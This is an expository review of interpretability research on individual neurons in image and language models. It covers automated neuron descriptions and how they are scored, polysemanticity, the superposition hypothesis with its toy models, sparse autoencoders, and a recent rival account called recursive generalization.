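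Because each head has its own weights, a neuron could in principle push the output in a different direction for every image. But Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effects with multiples of a single direction (plus a constant) and lost almost no classification accuracy. The approximation doesn't fully describe the effects, however. In layer 9, the main direction accounted for 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects and only 11.0% of the variance in the total effect of changing a neuron's activation.

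Gandelsman and colleagues then wrote each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of text vectors, chosen from a large pool such as 30,000 common words. Some neurons had a fairly clear theme, such as one whose top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". Another neuron's top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the image descriptions that fitted it best included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. They conclude that each neuron corresponds to several, often unrelated concepts.

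This seems to be the opposite of what Shone and Dunlap found in language models, but the two studies measured different things. The CLIP examples express each direction as a sum of 128 texts, and that many texts will usually include several themes, whatever the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap looked for two unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. The language model results are also expressed as tokens, so anything that leads to the same word counts as one concept, while CLIP's texts describe the contents of a picture.

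CLIP's mixtures affect its answers, though, so they are not just a product of the method. If one neuron responds to both ships and cars, adding certain ship-related objects to a picture might make CLIP classify it as a car. Gandelsman and colleagues used the texts to find such overlaps for a range of classification tasks, then generated pictures containing the misleading concepts. CLIP misclassified these pictures at a rate the researchers describe as significant.

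## Describing a neuron in words and testing the description

A person needs several minutes to read a neuron's top-activating examples and write down what they have in common, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have tried to automate the job. The obvious way to judge an automatic description, such as "names of Canadian cities", is to test how well someone who has only the description can predict the neuron's activation on inputs that weren't used to write it. A description can be too broad, so that some inputs fit it but don't activate the neuron, or too narrow, so that the neuron also activates on inputs that don't fit.

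### Formulas for an image classifier and a language-inference model

Mu and Andreas applied the same method to images and text. They scored descriptions by IoU, as Network Dissection does, but allowed a description to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a channel is active in 100 places and water appears in 200, and 60 places have both. The IoU of "water" is 60/240 = 0.25. Now suppose 85 of the 200 places with water are blue, and only five of those 85 activate the channel. Then "water AND NOT blue" covers 115 places with an overlap of 55, and the IoU rises to 55/160 = 0.34. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search keeps only the ten best at each length and extends those by one concept.

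The image classifier was a convolutional network trained to recognize scenes. The average IoU across the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. The description of one channel changed from "bullring" (IoU 0.05) to a list of sports fields and courts that excluded football fields (IoU 0.17). Mu and Andreas also read the long formulas for 128 channels and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated things. Some of the meaningful formulas looked odd. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

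Part of the gain from longer formulas comes from how they were chosen and scored. The search picked each formula using the same photographs it was scored on, and raising the length limit still allows every shorter formula. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the long formulas would predict activations on new photographs.

The second model performs natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A recurrent network encodes both sentences and a small MLP classifies the pair. Mu and Andreas described neurons in the MLP's last hidden layer, using concepts such as "the second sentence contains 'sitting'". Longer formulas raised the IoU here too.

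They then compared each neuron's IoU with the model's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. In the image classifier the correlation was 0.31, so the model was more accurate when easily described neurons were active. In the language-inference model it was −0.60, so accuracy was lower when such neurons were active. Several of that model's neurons followed crude rules, such as pushing the model toward "contradiction" when the second sentence mentioned sleeping.

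The opposite signs don't show that interpretable neurons help image models and harm language models, because the measurements differed in several ways:

- The image result is for formulas of up to ten concepts and the language result for up to three. This probably matters little, since neither correlation changed sign at other lengths.
- The image concepts were mostly objects and parts, which really do help to identify a scene. The language concepts were mostly single words, and no rule about single words can correctly decide whether one sentence follows from another.
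- Each image channel counted as active at its top 0.5% of positions. A language neuron counted as active whenever its activation was above zero, so one that fires on most sentence pairs can get a high IoU from a formula that is true of most pairs. One neuron reached 0.586 with little more than "the first sentence contains a noun", and Mu and Andreas themselves labelled its role unclear.

Their own conclusion is the safer one, that the relationship depends on which concepts the search can use.

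Mu and Andreas also tested some formulas by editing inputs. A channel that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When they made the water in a photograph blue, the classifier answered "grotto", and so did several other networks. In the language-inference model, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and a neuron for "nobody" helped push the model to the wrong answer, "contradiction". These edits tested predictions about new inputs, but Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand. They warn against treating the formulas as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

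### Sentences for image neurons

A formula can contain only concepts that someone has already labelled. MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, instead writes free text. They trained an image-to-text model on people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*). For a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most and searches for a description that is much more likely for the active regions than for image regions in general. If "an object" has a probability of 20% in both cases, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, whereas if "a dog's ear" has a probability of 5% for the active regions and 0.1% in general, the ratio is 50. The more specific phrase therefore scores higher.

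CLIP-Dissect, published by Oikarinen and Weng in 2023, uses CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, to score how well each photograph matches each entry in a list of concepts. It then picks the concept whose match scores across the photographs most resemble the neuron's activations. The method needs no labelled images or newly trained model, but the user has to supply the list of concepts, and it ignores where in the photograph the neuron fired.

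Bai and colleagues' own method, Describe-and-Dissect, combines existing models in three steps:

1. Crop the most strongly activating photographs to the regions that matter, and add the crops to the image set.
2. Caption the top images with one model, and have GPT-3.5 summarize what the captions share as five candidate descriptions.
3. Generate ten pictures for each candidate, run them through the network, and choose a candidate mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron.

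The last step can correct for a coincidence in the photographs. If a neuron's top images all show foxes in snow, pictures of foxes on grass and of empty snowfields help show whether it responds to foxes or to snow. In the researchers' crowdsourced comparison, people chose these descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest competing method. The researchers also say that MILAN often does poorly outside its training data. This too is a competitor's assessment, but it is plausible for a model trained on so few examples.

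### Explain, simulate and score

For language models, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned prediction into a single number. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give a clear account of the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and collect the passages that activate the neuron most.
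2. Explain: show GPT-4 some of these passages with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Simulate: give GPT-4 only the description and a passage, and have it predict the activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Score: calculate the correlation between the simulated and real activations over ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random.

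The strongly activating passages are there because most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample might contain almost no activity to predict.

The correlation is 1 if the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Here is an invented neuron on a five-word passage, with the activations that two descriptions might lead GPT-4 to predict:

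| Token | Real activation | "Mentions of Toronto" | "Canadian cities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halifax | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The real activations average 3, so their differences from the average are −3, −3, 7, −3 and 2. The "Toronto" predictions average 2, and their differences are −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives 6 + 6 + 56 + 6 − 4 = 70. The squares of each list add up to 80, so the correlation is 70/√(80 × 80) = 0.88. The correlation for "Canadian cities" is 0.92. The "Toronto" description misses one of the two cities but still scores well because the score depends mainly on the largest activations.

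Most of the real scores were far lower. The average was 0.151, and scores were lower in deeper layers and larger models. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons, with over 1,000 scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts that number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

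A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple description, or that GPT-4 failed to find it or to use it. There is some evidence for each. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its answer raised the scores. But Bills and colleagues also searched for directions across many neurons that would be easier to describe. They held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction to correlate better with them, wrote a new description and repeated the process. In layer 10, the directions they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the researchers optimized them for the score, while training had already fixed the neurons. Still, it shows that the same explainer and simulator can score well on some directions.

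### Better descriptions and easier tests

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This model has gated neurons, so they wrote separate descriptions for strongly positive and strongly negative activations. They marked the strongly activating tokens in the text instead of listing each token's activation as a number, which made the examples easier for the explainer model to use. They also used this model to generate 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the one that scored best.

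Extra attempts matter because the quality of a single description varies widely. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best description was of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while another was of mentions of stability and reliability. Choi and colleagues then trained the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions so that it needed fewer attempts, and trained a small simulator to do the scoring. The whole process cost about five cents per neuron.

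On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and those of a human expert 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could see the scores while revising but tried only about three descriptions per neuron. Because the simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with one that had not. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 to the expert's 0.34, but their score had dropped by more than a third. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the trained simulator may use patterns in the wording that a human reader would not understand.

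A single description also works poorly for a neuron with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write a broad description and split it into separate conditions. It then groups similar conditions and revises one description for each group up to five times, using the description's score as feedback. Scores were about 0.05 to 0.10 higher with revision than without it.

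| Study | Model described | Average score | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 0.15 | GPT-4 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, no special training |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | Small model trained for the task |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39–0.52, depending on layer | Small model trained for the task |
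| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 0.55–0.66 | As above |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.56–0.59 | As above |

Descriptions have probably improved since 2023, but the table can't show how much. The models and texts differ, and Choi and colleagues scored each neuron on 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones instead of five of each. Liu and colleagues examined only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model, so their scores are weak evidence about typical neurons.

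Their counts of meanings should also be read with caution. They report an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and two and a half in the other two models. But the earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to certain American university towns, and the three meanings they count for it look like one meaning at three levels of generality. The three are the town of Rolla, towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world.

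### A meaning that changes with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron often seemed to share a simple concept within one dataset, but a different concept in another. A later paper, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), describes these concepts as entirely unrelated. A description could therefore pass a test on new sentences from the same source and still be wrong about the neuron, even if a better explainer produced it.

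The sampling problem applies to any neuron, though this result may be weaker evidence about MLP neurons because the neurons studied were coordinates of BERT's final layer output. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Choi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used web text and chat conversations, but they pooled the two, so they did not check whether a description written from one would also fit the other.

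Another reply is to collect more examples and sort them. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, did this for GPT-2 small by grouping examples according to the products of weights and inputs, before the neuron adds them up. With weights (3, 2), the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 3) both give a total of 6, but their products are (6, 0) and (0, 6), so the two examples go into different groups. In one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1, so someone reading 20 examples would probably have missed the second. Foote used only examples with at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, so there could still be other behaviours among the weaker activations.

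### False positives, false negatives and effects

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They took each description to mean that the neuron activates on text that fits it and on no other text. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description.

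The neuron activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the text that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

A description with such errors can still score highly because the score is based on so few passages. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about half of what it covers. If 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the error will usually go unnoticed. EleutherAI, a research group, makes the related criticism that a description that just mentions "stop" can still get a high correlation when the neuron responds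 to "stop" only after "don't". Its alternative is to ask a language model which whole passages should activate the neuron or feature, which takes little enough compute to allow many more test passages.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas GPT-4 had written the descriptions from the strongest ones. Some of the false negatives may therefore be faint responses that have little effect on the model. This doesn't explain why the neuron failed to fire at all on 36% of the phrases that fit its description. The descriptions did carry some information, since descriptions paired with random neurons predicted essentially nothing.

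Some descriptions are hard to test because they are vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether question marks count.

The second test was whether the described neurons affect what the model does. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. In each layer, they replaced a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions best matched the concept.

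Choosing neurons by description worked no better than choosing them at random, except in tasks involving numbers. Choosing neurons whose measured activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, and in the first layer the top 20% chosen this way produced 80% of the effect. No single neuron changed the answer in any task.

OpenAI had already stated that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not its effects. Multiple neurons also contribute to the same behavior, so changing one neuron alone might have no visible effect even if its description is perfect. But the choice based on measured activations was subject to the same difficulty and did better, so the descriptions caused at least part of the failure.

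Bills and colleagues had also proposed a causal score. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, measures how much the model's predictions change, and compares this with the change from using the neuron's average activation. If the first change is 0.02 and the second 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. Because this took a lot of compute, they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. The causal score measures how well a description reproduces the neuron's own contribution, however small, whereas Huang and colleagues tested whether the neuron controls a particular answer.

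### Whether image descriptions faced the same tests

Researchers have mostly used easier tests for descriptions of neurons in image models. They have usually scored the descriptions by IoU or asked people to rate them, and neither method gives a number comparable with a correlation of 0.61. Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidate descriptions on new images, but only to choose between them, so it doesn't check whether other things might also activate the neuron.

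Researchers tested MAIA, a 2024 system in which GPT-4V designs its own experiments on image neurons, with a method closer to Huang and colleagues' search for false positives. Atkinson and Feucht explain that one language model turned the competing descriptions into prompts for an image generator, and another predicted from each description which prompts would activate the neuron most and least. The researchers then measured the activations. This test reveals descriptions that are wrong or too broad, but descriptions that are too narrow can pass because nobody searches for unrelated pictures that also activate the neuron.

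Researchers have since applied simulation to image networks too, using a model that matches images and text as the simulator. Descriptions from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect predicted activations poorly. Using people instead is costly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes a budget of three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per description, which was still expected to leave an error of 20% to 25% in the resulting correlation.

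Even the best-studied image neurons might score poorly under Huang and colleagues' rule that any activation above zero counts as firing. Curve detector 379 in InceptionV1 often fired weakly on images where Cammarata saw no curve, and each of these would be a false negative for the description "curves". Low scores for GPT-2 XL are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that language neurons are harder to describe than image neurons.

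## Neurons with several meanings, and the superposition explanation

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to exactly one. The word "unrelated" is needed because other kinds of neuron can also have mixed-looking examples:

- A neuron may respond to one broad concept. The Pythia neurons that fire on athletes' names mostly fire on any text about the same sport.
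- A neuron may respond to several facets of one concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a grocery-store neuron that responds both to the sign outside and to the rows of goods inside. Nguyen and colleagues described such neurons as multifaceted in 2016.
- A neuron may have one meaning plus some noise, as InceptionV1's curve detector 379 seems to.

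Olah and colleagues call a multifaceted neuron polysemantic only if its facets are unrelated. Under this definition, the InceptionV1 neurons that combine separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads are not polysemantic.

Researchers can separate noise from a second meaning by sampling examples from a neuron's whole activation range and checking whether the weakly activating ones share a theme of their own. Deciding whether two themes are related is harder. Foote suggests measuring polysemanticity by how many groups a neuron's examples form and how far apart they are. The examples of one neuron in GPT-2 small formed six groups, but two of them concerned numbers of events. Neurons with several related behaviours are quite common in that model, so counting groups alone would overstate how many unrelated meanings its neurons have.

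### The neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Cat faces and cat legs could be two facets of one concept, but Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars share. A shared shape should have appeared in images synthesized to activate the neuron, but those images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

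This is good evidence that each of the three activates the neuron, but weaker evidence that they are unrelated, because that is a person's judgement about the pictures. *Softmax Linear Units* says that some deep commonality is possible but calls arbitrary grouping the simpler explanation. A 2026 re-reading of the same neuron suggests that its meanings may be related.

Olah and colleagues also traced how one feature becomes mixed with others. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally pure car detector. Instead, the car neuron connects to a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, so the network mixes cars with dogs after having separated them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs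 as long as the two rarely appear together.

### The argument for superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed this suggestion into a general argument. It assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and then rests on three premises:

1. There are more useful features than neurons. A language model may know about people whose names make up less than a millionth of its training text, and it can't give each of them a neuron.
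2. Most features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely present. Most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.
3. A network can tolerate some interference, which is the error that arises when one feature's direction partly overlaps another's.

A space with n dimensions can hold at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. If the premises hold, training can therefore reduce a network's error by giving features overlapping directions. When there are more features than neurons, at least some neurons must respond to several features.

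Five features in two dimensions make the trade-off visible. Space their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The cosine between neighbouring directions is 0.31, and between directions two steps apart it is −0.81. To store the features that are present, add up their directions. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
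|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, a ReLU sets both negative readings to zero. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the two small positive readings and lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69. Larger weights can restore that reading to 1, but the same settings would turn a feature with a strength of 0.5 into a reading of about 0.28.

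When features 1 and 3 are both present, the code fails because the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in 81% of cases, compared with 8% if each is present a tenth of the time.

### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. They generated lists of numbers in which each number stood for a feature and was usually zero. A small network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it, with larger penalties for errors on more important features. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

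- When the features were always present, the two most important ones got a dimension each and the network ignored the rest.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the four most important ones formed two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, all five formed a pentagon, as in the example above.

In larger versions of the network, less important features went into superposition first, and the most important features kept their own dimensions longest. Without the ReLU at the output, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

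The pentagon says little about neurons, however, because the two stored numbers have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore put a ReLU on the compressed layer too. For ten features of varying importance and five neurons, they trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the best:

| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
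| 20–50% | Three have one feature each, and two share three features |
| 12% | One has its own feature, and four share six |
| 5–8% | All five share eight features |

One layer can thus contain both pure and mixed neurons, as happens in real networks. In a related experiment, where the network had to compute absolute values, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Someone looking only at such a neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it had one meaning.

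In the models, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, while features that always occurred together got directions at right angles when there was room. If real networks behave similarly, neurons should more often combine things that seldom appear in the same picture, such as dogs and cars, so the combinations need not be random.

Besides sparsity and importance, a training setting called weight decay can affect the degree of superposition, as *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports for a later toy model.

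Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over from toy models to real networks, but are much less sure that the toy models' regular geometry will. Their main evidence is that the toy models agree with some observations of real networks. For example, neurons with several meanings become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are more specific and presumably rarer. But later features are also more abstract, so people may find it harder to see what the images that activate such a neuron have in common.

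### Word pairs in Pythia

Researchers had reported mixed neurons in language models before the toy models appeared. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns per neuron in a small model. This shows that individual neurons can respond to several patterns, but superposition makes the more specific prediction that combining several mixed neurons can recover a clean feature.

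Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Pythia using 21 word pairs, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. For each pair, they used sparse probing to find single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from other pairs containing one of the same words. On a much larger sample of text, though, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. For one neuron, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning "Schönhe", so the usual list of top examples would have left out nearly everything else it responds to.

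Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security". Each also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample, because the neurons' other triggers differ. If each neuron has an activation of 1 for "social security" and 2 for some phrase that the other two ignore, the sum is 3 for "social security" and only 2 for each of the other phrases.

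Superposition suits word pairs especially well. The number of possible pairs is enormous, but only one pair of tokens can end at any given position, so two pairs never interfere with each other there. The neurons' weights also fit the explanation, because large input weights and strongly negative biases help filter out interference. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

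Several neurons can perform well together without superposition. For example, a model could represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. Only the three together would identify such people, even if each neuron had a single meaning. That explanation doesn't fit "social security" well, because the three neurons were mostly inactive when only one of the two words was present. The result is therefore the best direct evidence described so far for superposition in a language model's neurons. However, it shows only that the sum contains the information, not that later layers read it this way.

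### An activation function that discourages mixing

If mixing features in a neuron helps a model, preventing it should make the model worse. *Softmax Linear Units* describes transformers with an activation function, SoLU, that penalizes spreading a feature over many neurons. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax. The softmax values sum to 1 and are much higher for the largest inputs. For example, SoLU leaves the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) to four neurons nearly unchanged but reduces (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

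Three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages, and counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The difference was smaller at 64 layers, where 33% were interpretable in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model.

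On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after it recovered the lost performance and kept the gain in interpretability. But normalization scales up a layer's activations when they are all small, so features spread over many neurons could still pass through the layer. To check, one researcher classified about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after normalization than before it, though the check was informal and not blinded.

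The researchers call the recovery in performance circumstantial evidence for superposition, which seems right. The hypothesis predicts the recovery, but restricting activations could reduce performance for other reasons, and normalization often helps training in general. The researchers have also become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations may have other meanings at weaker ones.

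The 35% figure for ordinary transformers is well below the 76% of units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Both figures are based on strong activations, but AlexNet's raters compared image segments, which is quick, while the transformer evaluators had to skim several paragraphs for each example under a time limit. The gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but some of it probably comes from the procedure.

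### Sparse autoencoders in both kinds of model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for features directly instead of trying to prevent neurons from mixing them. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the neurons' activations, penalizing both reconstruction errors and the features' total activity.

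One of the researchers scored the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from their whole activation range. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could not form even a hypothesis. The median for features was 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to predict which tokens they promoted. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

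The features also capture much of what the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's output kept 79% of the layer's reduction in prediction error. The features reflect what the transformer learned as well as patterns in the text, because an autoencoder trained on the same transformer with shuffled weights found mostly features for single tokens and others that made little sense.

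The comparison is strong evidence that this model has directions that are easier to interpret than its neurons. The number of distinct features is less clear. The researchers chose the dictionary size, which ranged from 512 to 131,072 across runs. Larger dictionaries can split one feature into several, and one had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

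Neurons may still be a good unit for some purposes. Arora and colleagues later found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features for tracing behaviour in language models. They measured how few units are needed to account for a behaviour, whereas Bricken and colleagues measured how well people and Claude could interpret each unit. A few neurons could account for a behaviour even if each also had other roles.

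*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, which applied the same basic method to an image network, also found features that were easier to interpret than the neurons they came from. For example, a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side seemed to combine a general boundary detector with one specific to fur. The most detailed case is a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features: one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. When training penalized activity more heavily, this mixed feature became weaker and the other two stronger. This suggests the mixed feature was partly a failure of the autoencoder, but it also means the split depends on a setting the researcher chose.

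The image study presents selected examples and has no blinded scores, so the two studies can't show whether language neurons are more mixed than image neurons. The image study also covers only five early layers of InceptionV1, and the cat and car neuron is in a later layer.

### Other ways to get mixed neurons

A neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Suppose a layer has two gated neurons and represents only two features, A as (1, 1) and B as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons. Because the two directions are at right angles, a later layer can recover A by adding the activations and B by subtracting them, with no interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this possibility along with two others: features that are not directions, and representations that do not break down into separate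 features.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to build a language model without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so features could not be spread over combinations of neurons. The neurons were still polysemantic. A simplified case shows why. Suppose four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each have a different correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off:

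- If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token with certainty. In the other three contexts it has to divide its prediction among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82.
- If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens. The loss is ln 2 = 0.69.

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss even if A and B have nothing in common. Image classifiers usually train with the same type of loss, so this could happen in them too. A neuron might also start with one meaning and branch out to others during training.

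These alternatives limit what the toy models can establish. They show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse enough, and mixed neurons in real networks are consistent with that. But *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as "one hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity. To confirm it in a particular network, researchers would need to know which features the network uses and whether they outnumber its neurons. They knew this for the toy models because they had chosen the features themselves. No such list exists for real networks, and *Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open whether a statistical test could detect superposition without one.

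The car circuit in InceptionV1 has a separate car detector in one layer and mixes cars with dogs in the next. An inability to distinguish cars from dogs therefore cannot explain the mixing, but the circuit does not show that it happened because the next layer had too few neurons.

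## The rival explanation that a neuron branches out from one meaning

Cammarata, who helped find the car circuit in 2019, now thinks the group misread it. On 15 October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most neurons in modern models have one main function. He works at Goodfire, an AI company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

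His alternative is what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and branches into related meanings during training, and those can branch again. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step is easy to follow, but someone who saw only the finished neuron, responding to both "iy" and "do it yourself", would probably call it polysemantic.

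Superposition and recursive generalization both allow a neuron to respond to several things, but they differ on which things. Under superposition, a neuron can combine any features that rarely occur at the same time, whereas recursive generalization requires each addition to be close to something the neuron already responds to. Cammarata thinks that if superposition were right, researchers would learn almost nothing from a neuron's combination of meanings and would first have to untangle the network with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder. The toy models were less extreme than this, since which features shared a direction depended partly on which ones occurred together.

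Examining a fully trained neuron therefore can't always show which explanation is right, and evidence from training is more useful. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they spread to reasonable, neighbouring meanings. Choosing the least readable neurons makes this a fairly demanding test, although he also judged which meanings counted as neighbouring.

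### The image evidence, reconsidered

A network that stores a feature in superposition must be able to recover it. If InceptionV1 had stored "car" across a set of dog neurons, some later neuron should combine those dog neurons to detect cars. Cammarata says none does. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

He now regards the circuit as ordinary composition. The newsletter writer thezvi, who collected extracts from the essay and reactions to it, quotes him as saying that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A car detector could naturally feed into neurons like these.

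This is one of his better arguments, because whether a later neuron uses the combination depends on the weights, not on anyone's judgment of which things belong together. The argument removes the original example of superposition in a real network, but it doesn't explain the Pythia neurons that respond to both a word pair and many seemingly unrelated phrases.

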